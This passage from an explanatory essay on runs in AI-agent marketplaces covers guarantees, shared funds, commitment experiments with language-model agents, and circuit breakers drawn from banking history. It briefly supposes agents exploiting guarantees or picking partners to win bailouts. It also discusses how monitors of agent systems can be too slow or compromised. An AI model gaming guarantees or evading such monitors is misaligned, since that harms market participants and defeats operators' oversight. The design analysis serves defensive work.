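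These sums assume the contracts are good. The table shows what happens if they are worth less, assuming all fifteen buyers leave and a cancelled contract still brings in about three-quarters of its full-term value.

| Value of a contract at full term | Value if cancelled early | Guarantor's loss if the broker cancels everything | Guarantor's or lender's loss if the contracts run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
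| 1.131 | 0.850 | 1.061 | None |
| 1.000 | 0.750 | 2.569 | None |
| 0.800 | 0.600 | 4.830 | 1.815 |
| 0.500 | 0.375 | 8.222 | 6.338 |

The lender loses money only if the contracts turn out to be worth less than 0.920 units each. The broker is already insolvent below 1.034, because it could no longer pay all its buyers the promised 1.114. The lender can therefore lend to a slightly insolvent broker by mistake and still recover its money. A guarantor that set aside only 7% of balances has no such margin if it has to cancel the contracts. If the contracts fall in value, the guarantor can't keep its promise, and buyers who know this have a reason to run again.

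A small amount of help can keep lenders from leaving if it comes early. Anand, Gai and Marsili treat emergency loans and state guarantees as extra cash in the condition that determines whether lenders stay. The party with nine lenders in the earlier example fell half a loan short of that condition, so a credit line worth half a loan would have kept them all. Because of hysteresis, bringing lenders back after they leave takes more cash than keeping them would have.

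### The American guarantee of March 2023

Central banks have long lent to banks in a run. The classic advice, from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), is to lend freely at a high interest rate against good collateral. Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve on 9 March 2023, but it had pledged little collateral there in advance and couldn't transfer enough securities in time.

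On Sunday 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including the uninsured, would get their money in full. The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank in the cheapest way, so the authorities invoked an exception for threats to the whole financial system. They did not protect shareholders or certain bondholders. A special levy on other banks would cover the cost to the insurance fund.

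The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against government bonds and similar securities. It accepted the securities at face value, although many would have sold for less. The emergency lender in the broker example similarly lends 13.875 units against contracts that would sell for only 12.814 today.

The guarantee came two days too late to save Silicon Valley Bank. It was meant to stop runs at other banks but only partly did so, because it covered depositors at two banks that had already closed. Uninsured depositors elsewhere had to guess whether the government would do the same for them.

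That doubt helped bring down First Republic Bank in 2023. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there on 16 March to show their confidence, but First Republic lost about $100 billion of other deposits in the first quarter, and regulators closed it on 1 May. It also held many low-rate mortgages that had lost value, so depositors had reason to worry about the bank's losses as well as about other depositors withdrawing.

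### Funds that members share

Before the United States had a central bank, banks in New York and other cities sometimes guaranteed one another through clearing houses, associations that settled payments among their members. Gary Gorton describes this arrangement in *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (1985). In a panic, a bank short of cash could pledge assets to the clearing house and receive loan certificates, which the other members accepted in place of cash when settling payments. If the borrower failed and its collateral fell short, the other members shared the loss.

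The clearing house also stopped publishing each member's accounts and published only the combined figures, so depositors could no longer pick out the weakest bank. Hiding accounts would normally make depositors more suspicious, but the members had made themselves liable for each other, so depositors could learn most of what they needed from the combined figures. Gorton compares the group to a single firm that provided deposit insurance.

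The banks had a selfish reason to help, because depositors could not easily tell which banks were sound and a run on one could spread to the others. Members also knew the business well enough to judge a rival's collateral, and the clearing house could inspect or expel them.

Modern clearing houses for financial contracts keep a default fund that their members pay into. If a member fails, the clearing house covers the loss first from that member's own collateral and contribution, then from some of its own capital, and then from the other members' contributions. In September 2018, the failure of one electricity trader at Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden cost the other members about €107 million, roughly two-thirds of the fund.

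Brokers in an agent market could set up a similar fund. Suppose ten brokers like the one in the example join, and the fund must cover any two of them failing at once. It needs 2.122 units, so each broker contributes 0.212 units, or 1.4% of its balances, instead of the 7% it would need alone. But if all ten rely on the same wallet platform and fail together, they lose 10.6 units and the fund covers only a fifth of that.

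*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bank that would hold the balances of many owners' agents, and simulates how much ready money it would need to cover their payments. If 1,000 agents spend independently, a shared reserve can be 22% of what they would need in separate wallets. Pooling saves less when the agents' spending tends to rise at the same time. In a large pool, the figure rises to 40% if the correlation between agents' spending is 0.05, to 64% at 0.2 and to 88% at 0.5.

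Nagaraj and Lee show that when agents depend on the same AI model, adding more agents to a pool cannot reduce the expected loss in the worst cases below a certain level. A shared fund therefore works best among brokers with different models, wallets and assets. An operator can use its map of dependencies to check whether prospective members differ in these ways.

### Guarantees that encourage gambling

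The main objection to guarantees is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the losses. In the broker example, suppose the broker can replace its contracts with riskier ones that are equally likely to end up worth 1.5 or 0.6 units each. They are worth 1.05 on average, less than the 1.131 of the safe contracts.

Without a guarantee, a buyer that prepays this riskier broker gets 1.114 units if the gamble succeeds and 0.678 if it fails. The average is 0.896, so the buyer keeps its money. A guarantee of one unit raises the average to 1.057, which makes prepaying attractive. The broker's average profit is now 3.514 units, compared with 1.465 from the safe contracts. The guarantee has made a bad investment profitable for the buyer and broker that chose it, while the guarantor loses 2.415 units on average.

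Guarantors can respond in several ways, and the same figures show how well each would work.

If the guarantor charges a premium of 2.415 units for covering the risky contracts and nothing for the safe ones, the risky contracts earn the broker only 1.099 units, and the safe ones are the better choice. A flat fee would not change the decision, because the broker would pay it either way. The guarantor therefore has to know which contracts the broker holds.

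Capping the guarantee below 0.886 units would make buyers avoid the risky broker, but it would also weaken the protection against a run on the safe one. Even a guarantee of 0.886 units raises the chance of failure at which a buyer should leave only from 39% to 50%.

Britain had a partial guarantee of this kind in September 2007, when depositors ran on the bank Northern Rock. The scheme covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The run stopped only after the government promised to protect all deposits at the bank. Other schemes fully insure each depositor up to a limit, so only depositors with more than the limit have a reason to run, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

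**Collateral.** The broker could post its own money as collateral, which it would forfeit before the guarantor paid anything. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes this to reduce what an underwriter of AI agents has to pay. The gamble would become unattractive only if the broker posted about 4.1 units, or 27% of balances. Posting that much might put honest brokers out of business.

**Supervision.** The guarantor can forbid the risky contracts. In Xiang and colleagues' design, software allows the bank's operator to invest only in approved ways, and only if enough cash and assets remain to cover what the bank owes. This works better than an annual inspection if the software values the assets correctly. The software would not detect that an approved investment had become riskier.

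Some evidence supports the objection. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002) and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. This is a stronger argument for pairing a guarantee with supervision than for having no guarantee.

Agents could also exploit a guarantee without help from their brokers. A buyer agent that knows it will get its unit back has reason to choose whichever broker promises the highest return. Anand, Gai and Marsili warn that parties in a crisis may choose their partners, and what they disclose, to improve their chances of a bailout; software could search for such opportunities continuously.

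### Commitments among the agents themselves

The broker can survive eight refunds, so it will survive if seven buyers bind themselves to stay, and nobody has to put up any money. But a buyer who commits gives up its chance to leave before it knows whether six others will commit too.

Fu and colleagues tested three ways of making such commitments, using the same seven models and three games as before.

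In the **paid commitment**, the bank offers chosen depositors a bonus for staying. A depositor that accepts cannot change its mind, and gets the bonus only if the bank survives. In the **unpaid agreement**, the bank asks depositors to promise to stay without a bonus. A depositor that signs can leave after giving one round's notice. In the **coalition**, depositors organise themselves. Members see one another's balances and can vote to tell outsiders how much they have committed. Leaving takes three rounds, and a member that has left can't rejoin. The borrower's creditors and the project's backers have equivalent options.

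| Successes in 35 episodes | Bank survived | Borrower paid everyone | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid commitments | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Unpaid agreements | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Coalitions | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Coalitions cut the bank's failure rate from 77% to 26%, while unpaid agreements did best for the borrower. The two differ by only one or two episodes in 35, too few to choose between them on survival alone. But coalitions preserved more total value in the bank-run game, because fewer depositors withdrew and forced early sales.

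Payment helped less than one might expect, partly because a promised bonus adds to the bank's debts. Bonuses would add to the broker's debts too. After eight refunds, the broker's cushion is only 0.104 units. If it has promised seven buyers a bonus of 0.02 each, it owes another 0.140 and becomes insolvent at the eighth refund instead of the ninth. It then needs an eighth commitment to be safe.

Successful groups usually committed early. Where agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% where they committed 10% or less. The lower group includes all the episodes where agents could not commit, which exaggerates the gap. Among bank runs where commitments were possible, survival still rose from 58% where agents committed the least money early to 91% where they committed the most. Some of that increase may be because agents already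 inclined to stay were also willing to commit.

Some direct evidence suggests that commitments reassured other depositors. When coalitions were available, depositors who had not joined one put their own chance of withdrawing at about 20%, compared with about 53% late in the games without commitments. One Claude depositor put its chance at 5%, citing a certified commitment of 5.604 units and the lack of withdrawals.

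The results with coalitions differed sharply between models. The five models from other developers saved the bank in all 25 of their episodes. The two GPT models saved it in one of ten episodes and never saved the borrower. But GPT-5.6 Terra's coalitions saved the bank in three of five episodes under tighter financial terms, which should have made the task harder. With only five episodes per setting, it is hard to tell whether the GPT models resist coalitions or were partly unlucky.

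The commitments also changed what agents knew. Ordinary financial news reached agents one round late, but news of offers and commitments could reach them in the same round, before they decided. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a binding promise from the effect of fresher information. A fair test would give agents without commitments equally timely news.

In the experiments, the software blocked every withdrawal that would have broken a commitment. In a real market, the broker's payment system or a program on a blockchain would have to hold the money in the same way. An agent's statement that it intends to stay would be much weaker, because its principal could overrule the agent a minute later.

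An operator could also make commitments safer for buyers by adding a condition. A buyer would agree to stay only if at least six others had signed, and until then nobody would be bound. Fu and colleagues did not test this version. It would remove the risk of signing alone, although a buyer that later needed its money would still be unable to leave.

### Who could stand behind an agent market

Deposit insurance does not cover a prepaid balance with a broker if the broker fails, because the balance is not a bank deposit. Even if the broker keeps the money at an insured bank, the insurance pays only when the bank fails. In 2024, Synapse, a company that kept records for several American financial apps, went bankrupt. More than 100,000 of the apps' customers lost access to their money, and the insurance did not apply because no bank had failed.

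Commercial insurers have started to cover AI agents, but mainly against faults. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell introduced in November. It covers cases in which an AI tool exceeds its authority, leaks data, gives wrong answers or is manipulated. A buyer agent that correctly asks for a refund does none of these things, so fifteen such agents could bring down the broker without triggering any of the listed events.

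*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider market for AI insurance. Specialist policies pay up to $50 million. Insurers reduce the risk of many simultaneous claims by keeping coverage limits low and excluding some shared causes, such as a failure at an AI developer. How policies should treat harm from interactions between agents remains an open question. The lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the market's growth, but the paper's account of these gaps is not flattering to the industry.

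Some proposals would have agents' providers put up the money. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a provider registers a promise and deposits a reserve to pay users who prove that the provider's agent broke the promise. The initial reserve backs every user's session but has to cover only one payout. Like any bond shared by many promises, the reserve could itself suffer a run unless it were much larger.

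Marketplace operators offer few such protections so far. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a review of the agent platform Agentverse, found neither lending nor insurance there and rated the lack of insurance as a minor gap. That rating is reasonable for a market with few outstanding promises, but the gap would become serious if brokers began to invest large prepaid balances.

At today's volumes, the operator or the wallet platform is probably the most practical guarantor. It can see the refunds, it loses business if the market collapses, and it can afford to cover 7% of a small pool of balances. Xiang and colleagues also have the bank's operator absorb the first losses, with capital equal to 2% of deposits in their tests. That would be too little to cover the broker's fire sale, but it gives the operator a reason to choose investments carefully.

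A larger market would need more than one layer of guarantees. Trout and colleagues propose a scheme for AI catastrophes similar to the one for American nuclear power, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. In an agent market, a broker's own capital could cover the first losses, a fund shared by brokers the next, and the operator or a bank the last. A government would have little reason to join unless a collapse could hurt people outside the market.

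The guarantor should keep its money away from anything that might cause the run. A fund held in the same stablecoin or on the same wallet platform as the brokers' money could become unavailable just when the brokers need it.

### Whether help can arrive in minutes

The authorities took from Friday morning to Sunday evening to guarantee Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. An agent market might need a guarantee much sooner. In a simulation by Xiang and colleagues of depositors reacting to public news of a loss, automated agents claimed a bank's entire reserve within 27 seconds, while human owners took 2.6 hours. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a typical agent reacts in one minute and a typical person in six hours. But even if agents were ten times slower, the reserve would last less than five minutes, which is too little time for a committee to meet.

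Help that fast has to be ready in advance, since Silicon Valley Bank had trouble moving its collateral even overnight. The lender must have the cash, the broker must already have pledged its contracts, and software must release the loan without waiting for anyone's approval.

The backstop also has to be able to withdraw its own investments at any hour. In April 2026, after an attack on the blockchain project KelpDAO, borrowers took nearly all the USDC in Aave, a large lending program that runs on a blockchain. The amount that lenders could withdraw fell from $534 million to less than $25,000 and stayed that low for four days. A rescue fund that had put its money in Aave to earn interest could not have used it for a rescue during that time.

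When Xiang and colleagues replayed this freeze with their simulated bank, it made every payment on time with a cash reserve of 15% of deposits while depositors withdrew 10% of their money. If they withdrew 25%, the bank needed a reserve of 30%. Each extra ten percentage points of reserve lowered its annual return by about half a percentage point. Government debt is safer than Aave, but funds that hold Treasury bills pay out only on business days. To make almost every payment over a weekend when depositors withdrew 10%, the bank needed a reserve of 30% to 40%.

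An automatic lender must also decide whether the broker's contracts are good before anyone can inspect them. Under a cautious rule, it would lend only what the broker would get by cancelling its contracts that day, which is 12.814 units. With that loan and its own cash, the broker could pay thirteen refunds, up from eight, without cancelling any contracts.

A buyer that stays would then lose only if all fourteen others left. If it considers every number of leavers equally likely, it puts the chance at 7%. The lender would take its money first, so the last two buyers would get only 0.469 units each. A buyer should therefore leave if it thinks failure is more than 18% likely. At 7%, staying is still the better choice. People also have time to inspect the contracts before they decide whether to lend the rest.

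## Halting a run and reopening the market

An operator can also stop a run without lending anything, by blocking or slowing withdrawals. A halt costs the operator little and can take effect in seconds. But it keeps money from buyers who need it, and buyers who expect a halt may withdraw sooner.

### Five ways to slow or stop an exit

"Circuit breaker" is a loose term for several rules that do different things.

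| Tool | What it does | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Stops all trades in one item or market for a time | Sales into a falling price | Refunds, and trading elsewhere |
| Price band | Rejects trades too far from the recent price | Trades at absurd prices | A steady slide that takes the band down with it |
| Gate | Blocks or caps withdrawals from one party | Fire sales by that party | Holders who need their money |
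| Rate limit | Caps how much can leave in each period | A run too fast for anyone to respond | A run that goes on for many periods |
| Exit notice period | Puts a wait between a request and its payment | Fire sales, if the assets mature during the wait | Requests that agents file as a precaution |

The first two would not help the broker with fifteen buyers. A refund always pays one unit, so there is no falling price to trigger a band, and the buyers are withdrawing their balances, not selling them. An operator that copied a stock exchange's rules could therefore leave the broker unprotected.

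A kill switch stops the agents themselves. If an operator revokes every buyer agent's permission to act, the principals can still ask for their money by hand.

### Closing the gate on the broker

Suppose the broker announces that it will pay at most eight refunds before the end of the term. After the eighth, its remaining contracts will yield 7.902 units at full term, and it will owe the last seven buyers 7.798. Each of the seven will get its 1.114 units, however many of them also wanted to leave. A buyer that can wait therefore does better by staying, whatever the others do, and has no reason to run. A ninth refund would make the broker insolvent, and it could no longer guarantee these payments.

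Diamond and Dybvig found the same for their bank in 1983. They also found that a gate works perfectly only if the bank knows in advance how many depositors will really need cash. The table shows what the broker faces if each buyer independently has a 20% chance of needing its money during the term, and only the buyers that need it ask for it.

| Refunds before the gate closes | Buyers locked in | Fall in contract value the broker could then absorb | Chance of locking in a buyer that needs its money |
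|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8.2% | 35% |
| 5 | 10 | 6.3% | 6% |
| 8 | 7 | 1.3% | Below 0.1% |

A gate after the fifth or sixth refund is probably wiser than one after the eighth. Waiting for the eighth looks best only while the contracts hold their value, and it leaves a cushion of 1.3%, which is too thin for a broker whose assets nobody has checked lately.

The broker's existing rate limit of 3.75 units per round isn't enough to keep it solvent in a full run. The broker can pay out about 8.48 units in total before it becomes insolvent, but by the end of the third round a full run takes out nine whole refunds, or 11.25 units if part-refunds are allowed. The limit was in force in every bank-run game that Fu and colleagues played, and most of their baseline banks still failed.

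A rate limit alone would have to be about 0.7 units per round to keep the broker from failing during the twelve rounds. A limit of 3.75 units only delays the failure, though the delay is useful if a lender or an inspector can act within two rounds.

A cap on each buyer works better than a cap on the total. Suppose every buyer may withdraw up to half its balance. If all fifteen withdraw half, 7.5 units leave, and the broker can still pay the other half in full with the promised return. Being first in the queue then gives no advantage, which helps in a market where some agents are faster than others. However, a buyer in real need gets only half its money.

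A notice period removes the need for fire sales only if the contracts mature before the notice runs out. Fu and colleagues included notice periods in some of their commitments but never tested them alone, so their separate effect on AI agents is unknown. If agents can file notice without penalty and withdraw it later, a cautious agent could file every day just in case, and the resulting list of requests would look like a run. Withholding the return on any balance under notice would discourage this.

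### A five-second pause on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell to about 9% below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within the hour. According to a joint report published that September by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the market was already nervous when one investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored price. As fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

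At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange calculated that the orders waiting in the order book would push the price too far, and it paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Many buyers had withdrawn from those exchanges, and for several more minutes some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The market-wide circuit breaker at the time required a 10% fall, so it did not trigger. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had been trading, but let trades at less extreme prices stand.

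The SEC first introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual stocks and then, from 2013, the Limit Up-Limit Down price bands. For large companies, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The five-second pause is the best-known success of a circuit breaker, but it is one event, and buyers might have come back anyway. The price bands have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015 they set off nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that traders could not value while the shares those funds held were also paused.

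### Racing to beat the halt

The gate removes one reason to run but creates another, because buyers may leave early to avoid having their money locked in. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 25% chance that it will need its money before the end of the term, and that a locked balance would then be worth only 0.5 units to it because it would miss a payment. Waiting is worth 1.086 units on average if the gate is sure to stay open and 0.961 if it is sure to close. A refund now is worth one unit, so the buyer should leave once it thinks the gate is more than 68% likely to close. Each refund makes closure more likely, which leads more buyers to leave, even though the broker could pay everyone in time.

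A similar effect appears in share markets, where economists call it the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model investors who know that a large enough fall will close the market. Investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so those with risky positions cut them beforehand. Prices swing more violently near the limit, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading surges. Chen and colleagues report that market data fit these predictions. An earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang's *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017), states that the breaker itself makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price.

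Ordinary trading usually lacks strategic complementarity, but an approaching halt creates it, since every sale makes it more urgent for others to sell.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. On the first trading day, 4 January, the index fell 5%. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in seven minutes as investors scrambled to sell before the full-day closure. On 7 January, the market reached the 7% limit after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

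The authorities withdrew the rule that evening, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). BOFIT reports that the Chinese regulator itself said the circuit breaker had amplified volatility.

The two limits were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, and the 15-minute pause gave investors time to notice this. The American limits are at 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day. But there were also other reasons for Chinese shares to fall that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Later studies of minute-by-minute trading differ on whether there was a magnet effect.

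**Money market funds, March 2020.** Money market funds hold short-term debt, and investors treat them much like bank accounts. After runs in 2008, the SEC changed its rules. From 2016, some funds could charge a redemption fee of up to 2%, or stop redemptions for up to ten business days, if less than 30% of their assets could be turned into cash within a week. Funds published the share of these assets daily.

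In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in the prime funds open to institutions, which lend mainly to companies and banks. No fund used its gate or charged the fee. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021) found that investors left faster from funds whose published percentage of liquid assets was closer to the 30% threshold for gates and fees, and concluded that the threat of these restrictions made the run worse. Funds also had a reason to sell good long-term assets and hoard cash to keep the percentage up. The outflows slowed after the Federal Reserve announced loans against the funds' assets.

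Investors have reason to leave a fund that is short of cash even if it has no gate, so the rule doesn't account for all of the difference. The SEC still found the evidence strong enough to act on. In 2023 it removed the gates and the link between fees and the 30% mark. It also required funds to hold more ready cash and made institutional prime funds charge departing investors for the cost of meeting heavy redemptions. Like the broker's exit fee, this charge gives investors less reason to rush to withdraw before others.

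In a milder American case, the market-wide circuit breaker halted share trading on four days in March 2020. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and the market did not reach the next limit. But Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, asked whether so many pauses were necessary during a real economic shock, according to MIT Sloan.

The harm seems greatest when everyone can see the limit approaching and the closure would last long enough to hurt. The 2010 futures pause lasted five seconds and gave traders no time to anticipate it. A ten-day gate with a countdown published daily was close to the worst combination. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied". Software agents would probably react to a visible limit more consistently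 than people do, since they can read the countdown continuously and calculate the 68% themselves.

### Proposals for agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes tiered circuit breakers. Software would watch for warning signs, such as a jump in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking over a resource. It would first respond locally, for example by raising transaction costs or limiting transaction rates for unusually fast agents or one part of the market. The final tier would pause all non-essential agent activity. Each halt would automatically send the problem for analysis, and the market would fully reopen only after someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

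The paper also recommends having a way to safely stop individual agents, including any subtasks they have passed to others, and to restart them if the stop turns out to be a mistake.

Starting locally makes sense, because most faults are local and a small halt frightens fewer holders. But a tiered system has the same problem as the Chinese breaker if agents see the first tier as a warning of the second. Higher transaction costs would act as an exit fee. The 5% fee in the earlier calculation let the broker survive more refunds, but it applied from the start. A fee that begins only in a crisis gives buyers a reason to leave just before it begins. The proposal also needs to define "non-essential", because a refund is essential to a buyer that has a bill to pay. It includes no experiment or numerical trigger.

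Officials have mostly raised questions so far. Anand and colleagues, whose redemption experiments produced the hot stove effect, wrote in May 2026 that financial stability may require tools such as circuit breakers. In June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including their tendency to herd, according to Wang and Saxena. On 30 June, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden said the Bank of England's simulation work could explore this, and that it is unrealistic to expect a human to approve every action an agent takes.

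The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft guidelines the same month. It warned that people may find it "difficult or impossible" to override or reverse an agent's actions, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The guidelines are non-binding advice to firms about their own agents and would not give anyone the power to halt a market.

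Binding rules already exist for older trading software. Wang and Saxena note that American brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that European firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. They also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

A simulated share market gives some evidence on which halts would work. A false headline led 400 agents to sell and pushed the price down by about 9.6%. The Limit Up-Limit Down pause, which starts when the price moves too far from its five-minute average, never started in 300 trials with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. A faster rule held the fall to 1.1% by freezing agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp drop within one minute,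 without waiting for a language model to respond.

A halt could trap investors in a share whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this with true news that cut the value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the freeze and a limit on each agent's losses, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulated market includes traders who know the true value and buy when the price drops too low. The broker's market has no such traders, so the result supports fast triggers more than halting refunds.

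### Whether a breaker can act in time

Nagaraj and Lee study when a monitor with incomplete information can keep a system of agents within safe limits. Their condition is that the time to detect a problem plus the time to react must be shorter than the time the problem takes to reach the limit.

In one example, a trading agent's borrowing drifts towards a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. Each check gives only weak evidence, so the monitor needs about 35 of them to keep false alarms rare. If it checks every tenth of a second, it detects the drift in 3.5 seconds, well before the limit. If it checks every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes. By the same formula, one check per second would take about 35 seconds, which is also too slow. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a monitor that checks often enough by human standards may be too slow to help.

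Adding monitors helps only if they measure different things, because correlated errors limit their value just as correlated decisions limit the effective number of agents. Some problems also can't be detected by any of the installed monitors. For example, a market could count refund requests perfectly without detecting that the broker had replaced its contracts with worse ones.

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest result concerns actions that are instantaneous and irreversible, such as a completed payment. A monitor can detect such an action only after it has happened. If the monitor can't affect how often agents attempt these actions, more monitoring doesn't reduce the chance that one occurs. That chance falls only if the operator removes the agent's ability to take the action or adds a delay between the request and the point of no return. The result follows directly from the assumptions, but it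 is useful for design. For example, an operator that holds each refund for an hour can still stop it during that time, which isn't possible when refunds are paid instantly on a blockchain.

### Choosing the rules before they are needed

The trigger for a halt should measure what the halt protects, which for the broker is the number of refunds it can still pay. The operator can count this exactly, without waiting for statistical evidence, but has to recalculate it whenever the contracts lose value or another party freezes some of the broker's cash. The operator should also count refunds from a fixed date, because a trigger that compares today's refunds with a recent average could miss a steady run, just as the price bands missed the steady selling in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

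The broker's gate calms buyers only if they know about it, but publishing the limit also gives them a reason to withdraw before it is reached. A permanent cap on each buyer's withdrawals mostly avoids this problem because the terms never suddenly get worse.

A limit on agents' share of each day's trading volume, like the one in Kohli's simulation, slows their trading across the market without closing any of it.

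The scope of a halt should match the cause of the run. If one model has a fault, the operator can stop the agents that use it. If a wallet platform has frozen, every broker that keeps money there needs protection at the same time. If the halt is too narrow, the run moves elsewhere. In February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks, and people and firms withdrew money from banks in other states to replace what they couldn't reach. Other governors then closed their states' banks. Holders also sell whatever they still can, as USDC's holders did in March 2023 when they couldn't redeem their coins.

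Before halting withdrawals from one broker, the operator should check where that broker's buyers hold other balances and which brokers hold similar contracts. It may need to cap withdrawals from those brokers too, or publish evidence that they can pay. It should also expect agents to sell their locked balances to each other at a discount. These sales are usually safe to allow because they give agents that need cash some of it without taking any from the broker, but the operator should keep the discounted price from triggering other agents' alarms.

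The broker is a poor choice to decide when to stop refunds, because stopping them is an admission of weakness. Fund managers had that power in March 2020 and none used it. A committee would be too slow. It is more practical for software to stop refunds under a public rule, and for named people outside the broker to decide whether the halt continues. Refunds should resume after a deadline, such as 24 hours, unless those people publish a reason to extend the halt.

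If the software relies on several monitors, it should use their median reading rather than the average. Nagaraj and Lee note that one compromised monitor can shift an average by any amount, whereas the median of five remains reliable even if two readings are bad. The median is less precise, so the operator needs about 57% more monitors for the same accuracy.

Trades in progress need a rule too. The cancellations after the 2010 crash used a cut-off nobody knew beforehand, so traders who might have bought during the crash couldn't tell whether their purchases would stand. An operator can avoid this by stating in advance exactly when a refund becomes final. With a one-hour hold and one request every ten minutes, about six refunds would still be reversible when the gate closes. Those balances would go back to the broker, and the buyers would rejoin the others on equal terms.

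Deliveries that buyers have already paid for should continue, because stopping them would harm buyers who had stayed. An agent partway through a longer task may have ordered work from other agents, so its principal needs a list of those orders to decide which to cancel. The operator should stop the broker from taking new balances while the gate is closed, because new buyers' money would otherwise go to pay the old buyers who are leaving.

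### Reopening the banks in March 1933

By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, most American states had closed their banks or restricted withdrawals. On 6 March Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. Three days later Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act. It let the Federal Reserve issue new currency against almost any sound bank asset, and let a government corporation invest in banks that needed capital.

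The government then let the banks it judged sound reopen under licence, starting on 13 March in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, then in about 250 other cities, and from 15 March elsewhere. The evening before the first banks reopened, Roosevelt explained on the radio how banks work, why some would open later than others, and why money would be safer in a reopened bank than at home.

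People lined up to put money back in the banks. William Silber's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) reports that within two weeks they had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded. On 15 March, the stock exchange's first day back, share prices rose by about 15%. Of the roughly 17,800 commercial banks operating before the holiday, more than 5,000 did not get a licence straight away, and over 2,000 of those never reopened.

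Officials had only days to judge thousands of banks, so the licences can't have rested on thorough new inspections. Silber gives more weight to the new currency, which in effect guaranteed deposits in the reopened banks. But money alone could not have separated the weakest banks from the rest. The licensing system kept the weakest banks shut, which gave depositors a reason to trust the others and spared the government from supporting banks that were beyond saving. Some depositors of the closed banks, however, waited months or years for part of their money.

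### The stress tests of 2009

American banks stayed open in early 2009, but investors doubted that the largest ones could survive a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve and other regulators examined the 19 biggest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They estimated each bank's losses and income over two years if the economy did much worse than forecasters expected.

On 7 May regulators published the results for each bank. The 19 banks could lose about $600 billion in the bad case. Ten of them needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital and had six months to raise it. The Treasury had promised in advance to supply whatever they couldn't get from investors, but only GMAC, a car-loan company, turned to it. The other nine met the requirement without new public money.

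The recovery had other causes, since share prices had started to rise in March and the government had already supported the banks heavily. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but learned from the results how large each gap was. Once the size of a gap is known, a bank can raise enough capital to fill it, which it can't do in response to a vague suspicion.

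A similar exercise failed in Europe a year later. Regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and found that only seven needed more capital, a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, mostly because of its banks. The test was too easy, and regulators had little reason to look hard for larger shortfalls because no common fund was ready to cover them.

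### Steps for reopening an agent market

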